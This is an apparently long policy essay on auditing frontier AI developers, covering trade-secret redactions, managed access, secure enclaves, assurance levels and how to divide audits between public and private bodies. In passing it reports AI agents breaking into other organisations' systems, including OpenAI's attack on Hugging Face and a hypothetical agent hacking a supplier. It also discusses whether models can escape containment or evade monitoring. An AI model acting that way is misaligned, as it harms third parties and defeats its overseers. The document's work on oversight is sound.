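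A company can also give a legitimate reason for secrecy to hide a less respectable one. The blood-testing company Theranos cited trade secrets when it refused to explain its device, which didn't work reliably. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One claimed legal privilege over a security firm's report because its lawyers had helped commission it. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report, partly because the bank would have needed a similar one anyway. In 2021 Facebook cut off researchers who were studying its political advertising, citing users' privacy and an order from the Federal Trade Commission. A Commission official replied that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research.

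In AI, danger and commercial value are especially easy to confuse. In 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training method from its technical report on the model, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. Anthropic gave a similar pair of reasons in 2026 for redacting METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Both reasons can be true, but if danger were the main one, a company should be willing to show the material to a government specialist with no ties to a competitor.

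A developer should have to give a specific reason for each redaction, and someone who has seen the redacted text should say whether the reason applies. METR (2026) did roughly this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted version and assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them.

Security classifications are a poor basis for deciding what an auditor can publish. In describing its own data protection, METR (2026) puts model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in a single top category. That makes sense for storing files, but the public has a much stronger claim to know about an incident than about an architecture.

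### What is different about AI

One argument for special treatment is that an AI auditor often has to examine the trade secret itself. To find out whether training encouraged a model to deceive people, Apollo has to look at what the training rewarded, which a rival would also like to know. A person familiar with evaluators' past dealings with developers said this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

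A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confidential details of how it makes the drug, and inspectors visit its factories. However, the company usually has a patent, which discloses the molecule but stops others from copying it for years. AI developers rely more on keeping their methods secret. The FDA can also judge a drug largely by what happens to patients in trials, and publishing those results doesn't tell a competitor how to manufacture it. Publishing the results of AI evaluations similarly doesn't tell a competitor how to build the model, but explaining why a model behaves safely may require details of its training.

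Brokers let FINRA inspect their books, but those books mostly record past transactions. Regulators have had more trouble obtaining trading firms' computer code. In 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed that some automated traders make their source code available without a subpoena. The industry objected strongly, and the agency dropped the plan in 2020. Trading firms, like AI companies, resist inspection of what makes them money.

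A second difficulty is that some AI insights are short enough to remember. When the engineer Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project, he took thousands of files, and the company's logs later helped expose him. But an evaluator who learns that training works better with the data in a different order can leak that from memory, so searching bags and blocking USB ports won't prevent it.

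An outside evaluator could remember an AI developer's trade secrets and take them to a competitor, just as a chemist inspecting a plant could remember a catalyst. This adds to a risk that developers already face from their own employees, who know much more than a visiting evaluator and often move to competitors. California, where several leading developers are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a rival.

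The small number of developers also makes it hard to keep findings anonymous. In an industry with thousands of firms, an auditor can describe a failure without naming anyone, but with three leading developers, readers may guess which one it was. Averages can also reveal companies' figures. If two companies contribute to a study and the auditor publishes the average, each can double it and subtract its own figure to learn the other's exactly. With three companies, each can learn the average of the other two. Until the authorities withdrew it in 2023, US antitrust guidance for health care gave some protection to price and wage surveys with at least five contributors, none of which could account for more than a quarter of any statistic. A survey of the leading AI developers would struggle to meet that test.

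The market for large passenger aircraft is even more concentrated, dominated by Boeing and Airbus, yet regulators examine both companies' designs. Having few competitors makes anonymous publication difficult but doesn't prevent confidential inspection. It also creates a conflict over comparisons. Buck observes that easy comparisons push companies to improve, but also make it more damaging for them to share private information. He describes METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as deliberately very hard to use for comparing developers.

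Finally, evaluators may also work for a developer's rival or later join one. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared this in their 2026 negotiations. Accounting firms have the same problem, and companies accept it. PwC, for example, has audited the competitors JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America. But a large accounting firm can give each client a separate team, and an accountant who leaks a client's secrets can lose their licence. AI evaluators have much smaller staffs and no comparable licence.

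Comparisons with the FDA and FINRA weaken the case for refusing evaluators access. Both regulators see trade secrets because they can keep a company out of the market, a power that most AI evaluators lack. An AI developer that refuses evaluators may cite competition, but it can refuse mainly because no law requires it to give access. The case for limiting publication is stronger, since a patent would protect a drug maker after disclosure and an AI developer may have no similar protection.

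### Public committees with closed sessions

The FDA often asks a committee of outside experts for advice before it decides on a drug. The procedure keeps most of the discussion public:

1. The company gives the FDA its full application, and the agency's scientists analyse it.
2. The FDA publishes briefing papers, with confidential passages removed.
3. The committee discusses the evidence in public and hears from anyone who has asked to speak.
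4. If the members need to discuss a trade secret, the FDA can close that part of the meeting.
5. The members vote, and the FDA makes the final decision.

The members count as temporary government employees and can face prosecution for revealing trade secrets. An industry representative usually attends without a vote and has restricted access to other companies' secrets. Many committees also have a consumer representative.

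In November 2020, none of the 11 voting members of an FDA advisory committee agreed that a favourable trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it the following June, on a different basis, and three committee members resigned. Outsiders could judge the decision because they had heard the committee's objections.

An AI committee could discuss test results and the developer's safety argument in public, and go into closed session for training details. It would lose little credibility if the closed part were short. But if the safety argument depended mainly on training details, most of the meeting would be closed. The committee would also need someone to do the preparatory work that the FDA does. Without an agency that holds the complete file, committee members would see only what the developer chose to show them.

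### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets international inspectors enter commercial chemical plants as well as military sites. Governments and companies worried that the inspectors would learn secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, so the treaty allows "managed access" during short-notice inspections of suspected violations. The host can hide sensitive items but must still address the inspectors' suspicion.

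The inspectors and the host first negotiate which areas the inspectors will enter and how. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to whether a sample contains substances relevant to the treaty, so that the inspectors don't learn the rest of a company's recipe. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If the host refuses full access to something, it has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item is unrelated to a violation.

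The last obligation would be particularly useful in AI. Suppose Anthropic won't show METR a model's architecture, but METR suspects that one component makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Even if the component were a trade secret, managed access would require Anthropic to offer another way to settle the question, such as letting METR run monitoring tests with the component switched on and off.

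Random selection protects secrets but can miss rare problems. If ten of a developer's 200 training runs are bad and an auditor examines the records of 20 runs chosen at random, the auditor has about a 66% chance of seeing at least one bad run. If only one run is bad, the chance is 10%. Auditors could examine the riskiest runs in full and sample the rest, but they would need an independent way to tell which runs were risky.

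The precedent is weaker than it sounds because no government requested one of these short-notice inspections in the treaty's first 25 years. International inspectors carried out thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, which shows that competing companies can tolerate inspection. Inspectors also sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. But governments accepted the inspections by treaty, and an AI evaluator with only a contract can't insist on the same terms.

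### Company devices, firewalls and cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors view sensitive material on monitored company computers, so that the files stay on the developer's premises. This makes copying harder, but the monitoring may also show the developer which files worried the auditors. According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators also discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work. An observer might stop an evaluator from photographing a screen, but would also make staff less willing to speak freely.

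Companies planning a merger often appoint a "clean team" of people who can see both companies' prices and costs but have no part in setting prices. The team gives managers only general conclusions, so if the merger falls through, neither company has learned its rival's prices. Similarly, one team could examine an AI developer's training methods and give a wider group of auditors only the facts relevant to safety.

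Some evaluators already limit what their own staff can learn about developers' models. METR has six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only researchers working on an unreleased model's evaluation can see its outputs, and staff use an animal codename such as "playful-panda" in place of both the model's name and the developer's. New employees practise answering awkward questions, because even saying that METR doesn't have access to a model can reveal something. Apollo Research also hides the names of models and developers from its own staff where it can.

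These firewalls can reduce what the public hears from experts. METR tells its staff to base comments about developers only on public information and to avoid sweeping statements, such as saying that no company is close to a certain capability. The rule prevents leaks, but it also stops some of the best-informed people from correcting misleading claims.

The two security incidents that METR disclosed in August tested its firewalls. Thieves stole a key from a server belonging to a researcher who had no access to sensitive data. They used model credits worth about $600,000 but got no developer's secrets, so the separation worked. Around the time of the second incident, a bug could have let outsiders read some outputs from non-public models that METR had accidentally put in the wrong database. METR believes nobody exploited the bug, but the mistake shows why developers want evidence of good security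 before they share more.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between developers and audit organisations. They accept that a long period could be impractical when so few people have the right skills, and suggest that recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical work without leading the audit. In California, a contract that stopped an evaluator from taking a new job might be unenforceable. A law could restrict the audit organisation instead, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does in finance. When a company hires a senior finance executive who worked on its audit, that person's former firm generally can't audit the company for a year.

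Reuters also reports discussions about stopping evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks but make an evaluator more dependent on one company's goodwill. It would also make comparisons harder, since nobody would have seen both companies' practices first-hand. Separate teams within one evaluation organisation would preserve more independence, if it were large enough to staff them.

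### Publishing conclusions without the evidence

An auditor can publish its conclusions and withhold the facts behind them. METR (2026) did this in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research. Anthropic had relied on internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and other private evidence. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each place where private evidence informed its conclusions.

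How much readers have to trust an auditor depends on what its report leaves out. By Buck's definition, an auditor that publishes a fact readers can't check isn't laundering evidence, as long as its conclusion rests on facts in the report. "The monitor was off for six days" is such a fact, while "monitoring was adequate" may depend on private facts and a standard the reader doesn't know. A whistleblower or a later leak could also prove the six-day claim false. Where secrecy permits, auditors should publish specific facts alongside their overall judgements.

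Auditors also have secrets, such as their test questions, and some questions about biological weapons would be dangerous to publish. Readers may then have to trust both the developer's reasons for redacting a report and the auditor's description of its tests.

A second auditor with access to the same evidence could check whether the conclusion follows. Brundage and colleagues want full reports to be detailed enough for another auditor to reproduce the main steps. They also want the auditor to confirm that the public summary is fair, and disputes about redactions to go to an arbitrator. These measures take time and give more people access to secrets, but they make the public less dependent on one organisation's judgement.

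Second auditors would help less with what an auditor leaves out to preserve its relationship with a developer. After investigating OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood acknowledged that they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after future incidents. This affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report, according to Reuters, though they stood by their findings. A second auditor that depended on the same companies for access might make the same choices.

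### Running tests without seeing the data

Cryptography and secure hardware can protect both sides' secrets during a test, much as the secure server did in the pilot with a small Google model. One method uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that is designed to stop even the computer's owner from reading what happens inside. A test might work like this:

1. The developer and auditor inspect the program that will run the test.
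2. The developer supplies the model and the auditor supplies the questions, both in encrypted form.
3. The chip produces a signed record of the program it is running.
4. If the record matches the agreed program, both sides release the keys needed to decrypt their material inside the enclave.
5. The program runs the test and releases only the results they agreed to share.

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, using Nvidia's H100 chips and software from the non-profit OpenMined. According to Brundage and colleagues, the tests had covered only small models that were not in commercial use.

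Readers have to trust the chip maker and whoever checked the program, and researchers have found weaknesses in several kinds of enclave. The auditor also needs proof that the developer supplied the same model its customers use. The developer could calculate digital fingerprints of the enclave's version and the customers' version. If the fingerprints matched, the weights would be the same, but the customers' version might still have different filters.

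An enclave works well for questions the auditor can specify in advance, such as how often a model produces working attack code. It is less useful for searching staff messages for unexpected problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. For example, the auditor could ask it whether any engineer had objected to a release, without reading the engineers' messages. But a summary can be wrong or incomplete, as METR and Redwood found when they used AI agents to analyse OpenAI's records. A summary would be even less persuasive if the developer supplied both the messages and the AI that read them. The auditor should at least be able to check a random sample of the originals.

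### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show how much an auditor had to take on trust. Each level describes how much access the auditor had and how much confidence the auditor's conclusions deserve. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, since an auditor could establish with high confidence that the company's safeguards are poor.

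| Level | Access | What auditors can detect | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks or months with several versions of a model, including some with safety filters off, plus some documents and interviews | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in the company's documents | Differences between documents and practice, or deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | At least several months, with some view of the model's internals, samples of training records, incident reports and interviews across the company | Negligence, selective use of test results and broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs or skilled fraud |
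| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years, with full access to models and training data, and authority to examine any system, process or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous access for several independent teams, with surprise inspections and hardware checks | Deliberate deception by a determined company, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

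AAL-1 audits are possible now. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk among the first. METR (2025) notes that much of the evidence it cites was already in the public version of Anthropic's report. Audits at this level require developers to reveal relatively little, but auditors have to accept many of the developers' statements.

At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They might repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. The January 2026 proposal projected that this level would be feasible by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in ways to protect trade secrets. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

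The higher levels need independence as well as access. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer would pay the auditors, and an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. AAL-4 is meant for situations with very low trust, such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China, and would probably need government involvement. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they were very uncertain.

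Their cost estimates are also rough. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. For the leading developers, the money would matter less than the disclosure. Each higher level gives more people access to more secrets, so the risk of a leak is greatest in the audits that deserve the most confidence.

Completeness is the hardest requirement to meet. An auditor can study every file it receives and still reach the wrong conclusion if an important file is missing. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI supplied a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the researchers' third visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Reuters does not suggest that OpenAI had hidden anything, but less attentive investigators might have relied on the incomplete set. At the higher levels, auditors would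 compare records of computing use with the list of known training runs, sample logs at random, and offer employees a protected way to report omissions.

The 2026 agreements show how secrecy currently limits the assurance auditors can provide. METR's team at Anthropic has more access than an ordinary AAL-1 audit requires, but it can't normally see the models' architecture, so it can't reach AAL-3 however long it stays. Apollo's access at OpenAI covers only agreed models, periods and questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo may be able to answer those questions with considerable confidence, but those answers wouldn't justify the same confidence in the company as a whole.

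### What can be copied

The features of earlier cases fall into three groups according to how secrecy affects them. Separately, some would need a law before anyone could use them in AI.

| Feature | Where it comes from | Does it transfer? | Reason or necessary change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected groups choose their own representatives | Prince William Sound | Unchanged | Choosing members doesn't reveal secrets |
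| The company must tell the regulator about new safety-critical features | US aviation since 2020 | Unchanged | The regulator can keep the details confidential |
| Someone other than the company chooses and pays the auditor | Gujarat | With changes | The small pool of auditors must exclude anyone with close ties to a rival |
| A second team repeats some measurements | Gujarat | With changes | It works for model tests, in an enclave if necessary, but not for judgements about management |
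| Regulators receive the full audit report | EU online platforms | Unchanged | Officials aren't competitors, and the law can punish leaks |
| The public receives a redacted report | EU online platforms | With changes | Each redaction needs a specific reason that the auditor can challenge |
| Full-time examiners can demand records | FINRA | Unchanged | They don't return to jobs at a competitor after each inspection |
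| Staff from rival companies inspect one another | INPO | Does not transfer | Visitors could take useful methods back to their employers |
| Companies vote on one another after reading confidential reports | Global Network Initiative | Does not transfer | Developers would remove the technical details that the voters needed |
| The body publishes all its work by default | Prince William Sound | Does not transfer | Developers would withhold their most important evidence |
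| Examiners work permanently inside the company | Large US banks | With changes | They need separate teams, limits on changing jobs and a right to publish their conclusions |

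## Which body suits which audit

Secrecy rules out some ways of auditing AI developers, and the right choice among the several that remain depends on what the auditor has to find out. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon takes different people and powers from checking whether managers followed a procedure. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for dividing such work between public and private bodies. The method is derived from nine regulated fields, including aviation, medical software, accounting, credit ratings and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Eight of the nine are in the United States and one is in the EU.

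### A three-step method

Stein and colleagues split every audit into three stages: developing the tests or rules, collecting the evidence, and judging it. A different body can handle each stage. In the United States, for instance, private auditors collect and judge the evidence about radio devices, and the government judges only the auditors.

The method has three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is more critical if a failure could badly harm outsiders, if nobody understands the risks well, if the evidence is sensitive or if the company's claims are expensive to verify. A critical audit needs a public body or specialists whom a public body appoints.
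2. Work out who has the necessary staff, expertise and access, or could build them efficiently. This matters most for less critical audits. If there are many of them, private firms will usually cope better than a government office.
3. Choose the auditors whose strengths match. Public bodies can be the most independent, but they find it hard to expand quickly. Firms that the company selects are flexible but have a reason to be lenient. The company's own staff know the product best but are the least independent.

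Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. A testing team might combine officials, government-appointed outside experts and senior staff from the developer. Private auditors could handle most governance and security audits, as well as black-box tests such as standard benchmarks. The public body would accredit these auditors and hold them to quality standards.

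The result depends heavily on how dangerous the user thinks AI is. Stein and colleagues scored each field from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on the four criteria in the first step and three other factors, such as how far a few companies dominate the market. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants averaged 2.66 and credit ratings 1.5. AI's average could range from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on the assumptions. A sceptic could therefore use the method to justify treating AI much like credit ratings, and a pessimist to justify treating it like nuclear power. The sensitivity score also relies on government restrictions on sharing information, which AI mostly lacked in 2024, so it captures little of the commercial secrecy that makes AI audits difficult.

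Stein and colleagues describe who carries out audits in each field but did not measure how well the audits work. They class aviation as a field with heavy government involvement at every stage. That is accurate for the formal arrangement, but Boeing did most of the certification work on the 737 MAX. A government that copied only the formal arrangement could end up with the same gap between its official role and the work it actually does.

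### The staff a public body would need

Stein and colleagues estimated how many people a government would need by counting the relevant staff at other American regulators, then scaling the numbers to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024.

| Field | Government staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
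| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

One study concluded that if AI ranks among the most critical fields, a country like the United States would need hundreds of public employees for audits. It put the share of technical staff in aviation and medical devices at 70–90%.

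These figures are very rough. The nuclear estimate multiplies a few dozen people by a large factor based on a guess about the size of the market. For accounting, Stein and colleagues counted only two SEC officials, who deal with the appointments and budget of a separate accounting regulator. They left out that regulator's own inspectors, which makes supervising private auditors appear to need almost no staff.

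Stein and colleagues also asked 11 experts how much work each kind of AI audit would take. If the risks were high, each of the four most demanding kinds of model test could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month, so all four would take 40 to 400 person-months per model. A developer that released a major model every 110 days would need 11 to 110 full-time testers, and six such developers would need about 66 to 660. This broadly agrees with the estimate of hundreds, though some of the work would probably overlap.

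### What has changed since 2024

When Stein and colleagues wrote, people still disagreed about whether advanced AI would seriously harm outsiders. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. These incidents make it harder to give AI a low score for potential harm, even though they were not catastrophes.

They also weaken the case for leaving security to private auditors. Stein and colleagues define a security audit as a check on the systems that keep unauthorised people away from a company's technology and data. An auditor must now also check whether the company can contain its own models. This check requires some of the same skills as testing a model for dangerous behaviour, so a private security firm and a government laboratory working separately could each miss part of the problem.

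Sensitive access is no longer a good way to distinguish public auditors from private ones. METR, a private non-profit, now works inside Anthropic with employee-level access. However, METR can't insist on that access, as a public body with legal powers could.

Governance audits have turned out to be less routine than Stein and colleagues assumed. Checking whether a company followed its policy is similar to work auditors do elsewhere, but judging whether the policy is adequate is much harder. Even applying a policy can be contentious, as when METR disagreed with Anthropic over an early-warning threshold.

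Revenue is a poor guide to staffing because the industry is growing. If revenue quadrupled, the estimate based on aviation would rise to between 2,400 and 3,600 people, even if the same few developers released the same number of models. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the industry's size need not match the demand for audits. The number of models and the difficulty of testing them would be better guides.

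### Five audits for one developer

Suppose a developer called Fernley plans to release a model that is unusually good at biology and computer security. Fernley needs a dangerous-capability test of the model, a security audit and a check that it follows its own safety policy. One of Fernley's AI agents has also broken into a supplier's server, so someone has to investigate. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

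Stein and colleagues do not cover the last two tasks, but their criteria are still useful. The ratings below are judgements, and changing them can change the choice of body.

| Task | Possible harm | Uncertainty | Sensitivity | Cost of checking | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | High | High | High | High | Government testing institute with appointed specialists |
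| Security audit | High | Medium | High | Medium | Private firm for routine controls, government team for advanced attacks |
| Safety-policy check | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Private auditor assigned by a regulator |
| Incident investigation | High | High | High | High | Public investigator with legal powers |
| Acceptable risk | High | High | Low | Not applicable | Public authority, advised by a mixed committee |

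The government should lead the capability test because the testers may need classified knowledge about weapons and a version of the model without safeguards. It doesn't have to write every test itself. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) sets out four options: the government writes a test, works with contractors, funds third parties through grants or leaves the work to AI companies. A contractor could write secret biology questions for Fernley's model, and Fernley's engineers could help connect the testing software without seeing the questions.

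An independent non-profit with security clearances is a reasonable choice for someone who distrusts the government, especially if the government wants to buy Fernley's model for its armed forces and so has its own reason to want it released. A regulator could appoint the non-profit so that Fernley still doesn't choose its own tester.

For the security audit, a private firm could check routine matters such as who can access the model's weights and how quickly Fernley fixes known vulnerabilities. Government specialists would simulate an attack by a hostile state, and model evaluators would test whether Fernley's agents could escape their restrictions. People who worry mainly about ordinary criminals might leave the whole audit to the private firm, while those who think a theft of the weights could be catastrophic might put the government in charge of it.

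The safety-policy check suits private auditors because most of the evidence consists of documents, logs and interviews, and every large developer will need one regularly. The regulator should assign the auditor and set a fee that covers the work, for the reasons Gujarat's pollution audits made clear. If embedded evaluators already worked at Fernley, it might be reasonable to give them the job instead, because they would know which records to ask for, though they might also have become too sympathetic to the staff.

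The incident investigator should be able to demand logs and question employees before evidence disappears. It should also be separate from Fernley's regulator, which may have missed a warning. Accident investigators could point out failures by both Boeing and the FAA over the 787's batteries partly because they worked for neither. But for a minor incident, a private evaluator might be better. It could start sooner, and employees might speak more freely to someone who couldn't penalise the company.

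Deciding how much risk is acceptable is different from measuring it. Suppose specialists estimate that releasing Fernley's model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. That averages one death every ten years. Some people would accept this risk if the model sped up medical research. Others would reject it because the deaths would come all at once and could include people who had no say in the release. The specialists' estimate could also be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the average could be one death a year or one a century.

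More technical knowledge would narrow the estimate but wouldn't settle the disagreement. A mixed committee could explain what different groups would accept and why, and a public authority would make the decision and be accountable for it. Someone who thinks only elected politicians should make such choices could reasonably ask the legislature to set the limit instead.

### What a mixed committee can do without the secrets

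A mixed committee can also help write the standards that auditors apply. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that writing AI audit standards once and leaving them unchanged is actively harmful, because inconsistent and outdated standards pile up. They point out that within a year, ChatGPT changed its underlying model and gained the ability to handle images. Programmers also turned models that only produced text into agents that could carry out multi-step plans, a use that earlier tests had not anticipated.

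A proposed AI Audit Standards Board would be a permanent body that updates audit methods and issues guidance when new questions arise, as the American accounting standards board does. It would rely mainly on principles, with some minimum rules and working groups for uses such as medicine. Auditors would report what they found and governments would decide what to require, so the board itself could not stop Fernley's release.

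Some of their suggestions would make audits more useful even without the board. They want auditors to report a serious failure even if the company fixes it before release, since a company that submits one unsafe system may have deeper problems. They also want confidentiality agreements between companies and auditors to be public. Readers would then know what Fernley's auditor was not allowed to say, without learning the secrets themselves.

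Manheim and colleagues want people who benefit from AI and people harmed by it to help decide what auditors examine, but they don't say how many seats each group would have or who would choose the members. Their conclusion describes a board of people who build audit systems and carry out audits, with cooperation from regulators and industry. Such a board could easily become a committee of specialists unless its charter guaranteed places for others.

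The choice of members affects which problems get attention. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a working group on AI oversight that would reportedly include only government and industry. The research institute Data & Society objected in *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* that this could formalise collaboration with the companies under evaluation. It said the group left out independent researchers, civil society, workers' representatives, consumer advocates, state regulators and affected communities.

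Data & Society also argued that testing frontier models before release would not be enough, because many harms depend on how people use AI afterwards. If Fernley sold its model to hospitals, a nurse on the committee might ask whether staff had time to check its advice. An expert in biological weapons could easily overlook that question, and nobody would need to see the model's weights to ask it. This is a good reason to include more people when deciding the scope of audits, but not necessarily to give all of them access to the confidential evidence.

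A mixed committee could also help choose the auditors. Its members would compare applicants' qualifications, funding, past errors and ties to developers, then approve a pool from which the regulator would assign auditors at random. This takes some expertise, but most of the information they would need is about the auditors, not the models.

Judging redactions is harder for people who can't read the missing text. One solution would be to give them a log with a reason for each redaction and let a reviewer who is cleared to read the full text answer their questions. Suppose Fernley removes 40 passages from an audit report and labels 30 of them trade secrets. The reviewer tells the committee that six of those 30 describe a monitoring failure. The committee could rule that the public should learn about the failure, and the reviewer could write a sentence that discloses it without revealing how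 the monitor worked.

The committee would still depend on the reviewer to describe the passages honestly, so Fernley shouldn't choose that person. A second reviewer could check a random sample. Committee members could also compare how often different companies used each reason, which might reveal a developer that treated almost everything as a trade secret.

### The case against civil society seats

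A mixed committee may not know enough to ask the right questions. Its members might order tests of Fernley's public product without realising that some customers used a version with weaker filters. The citizens' council in Prince William Sound addressed this problem by hiring staff and commissioning specialists. An AI committee would need a budget to do the same. Even then, it shouldn't overrule the testers on a technical finding merely because most of its members disagreed.

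Delay is a more serious objection in an industry that releases major models every few months. If the committee met four times a year and had to approve each audit, developers might wait for months or release their models anyway. The committee should settle the general rules in advance and have a deadline for advice on particular cases. If it missed the deadline, the regulator would go ahead without the advice. Fernley's regulator should also be able to stop a dangerous release without waiting for the committee.

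Leaks are less of a concern if committee members never receive the most sensitive material, though they could still learn something valuable, such as a model's release date or its failure on a test. Penalties for leaks would help, but strict secrecy could stop a consumer representative from consulting the people she represents. The committee should do most of its work from documents it can publish.

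Interest groups could also capture the seats. A union might use its seat to slow automation, or a publishers' association might press for copyright payments, when the committee is supposed to discuss safety. Well-funded groups can send experienced staff to every meeting, while a small patients' group may struggle to send anyone. Some groups may take money from a developer or its competitors. Manheim and colleagues admit that their board would not solve capture.

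Companies have interests too, so removing civil society groups from a committee would not make it neutral. Members could disclose their funding, serve limited terms and stay out of decisions that affected their donors. Affected groups could choose their own representatives, and the committee could pay the expenses of those with little money. These rules wouldn't remove every conflict of interest, but they would make it harder for one group to use the committee for its own purposes.

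Some critics of industry have the opposite worry, that a few civil society seats would make a weak process look legitimate. Members would need the right to publish a dissent and to receive written reasons when the regulator rejected their advice. Without these rights, civil society groups might do better to stay outside and criticise the process freely.

### A test against security rules elsewhere

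Evidence from other industries supports parts of this division of work but raises doubts about the government's role. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines seven American security regimes covering fields such as nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health records and payment cards.

The study gives strong reasons not to let Fernley certify its own security or compliance. The US Defense Department used to accept contractors' own statements that they met its cybersecurity rules. In 2019 its inspector general checked a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. Some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Many contractors now need an independent assessment.

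Outside checks can also fail. Companies that handle payment cards use external scanning tools to look for weaknesses in their networks. Independent researchers found that some scanners missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious problems still received certificates. Fernley's regulator should therefore have a second team repeat some of the private auditors' technical checks.

The results for government bodies are worrying because the allocation gives them the most dangerous tests. Between 2010 and 2023, the office that enforces health-data rules lost 30% of its investigators while complaints and incidents rose sharply. The government's programme for approving cloud services became so slow that some agencies used services it hadn't approved. The law behind the security rules for chemical facilities expired in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce them. If Fernley's government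 can't maintain a qualified testing institute, it would do better to appoint private specialists than to wait for officials it may never manage to hire.

An industry body would not be a safe substitute for the regulator. The electricity industry's reliability organisation relied on voluntary standards for years, but some companies didn't fully follow them. It asked for legal powers and received them in 2005. Members of SAFA, the planned standards body for frontier AI, could also fail to follow a rule fully if they found it expensive.

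For AI, Mitch and colleagues set out four options, from government-enforced standards to self-regulation, without recommending one for every case. They say the choice depends on the purpose of the rules, how dangerous AI seems and whether market incentives are enough to deal with the risk. The strictest option would give the government a larger role in security than Stein and colleagues recommend. It would use government inspections and simulated attacks by security specialists from federal agencies, who already offer such services to defence contractors. It would apply the toughest requirements to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but let their developers decide how to meet some goals, such as keeping a hostile state from stealing the weights.

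That flexibility has a drawback, which also applies to the principles Manheim and colleagues prefer. A rule that requires multifactor authentication is easy to audit but may encourage a company to do nothing more. A goal of stopping hostile states leaves room for better methods, but auditors need enough expertise to judge those methods and may disagree with each other. Fernley's committee could set the goal, and specialists could write detailed rules for the controls every developer should have.

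Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to say which regimes produce the best security, so their study can't show that this allocation would work better than another. It also provides little evidence about civil society seats. They argue that consulting those affected by rules makes the rules more practical and improves compliance, but by "those affected" they mostly mean the companies that have to comply. The advisers on payment-card security, for example, represent banks, merchants and payment processors, not cardholders. The industry-run body that they sketch for AI has a "multistakeholder governance structure", yet its committees would consist of developers, security experts and non-voting government liaisons.

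A mixed committee for AI would therefore be partly an experiment. It should publish its recommendations and record which ones auditors followed and what those auditors found as a result, so others can judge whether its advice was worth the delay.
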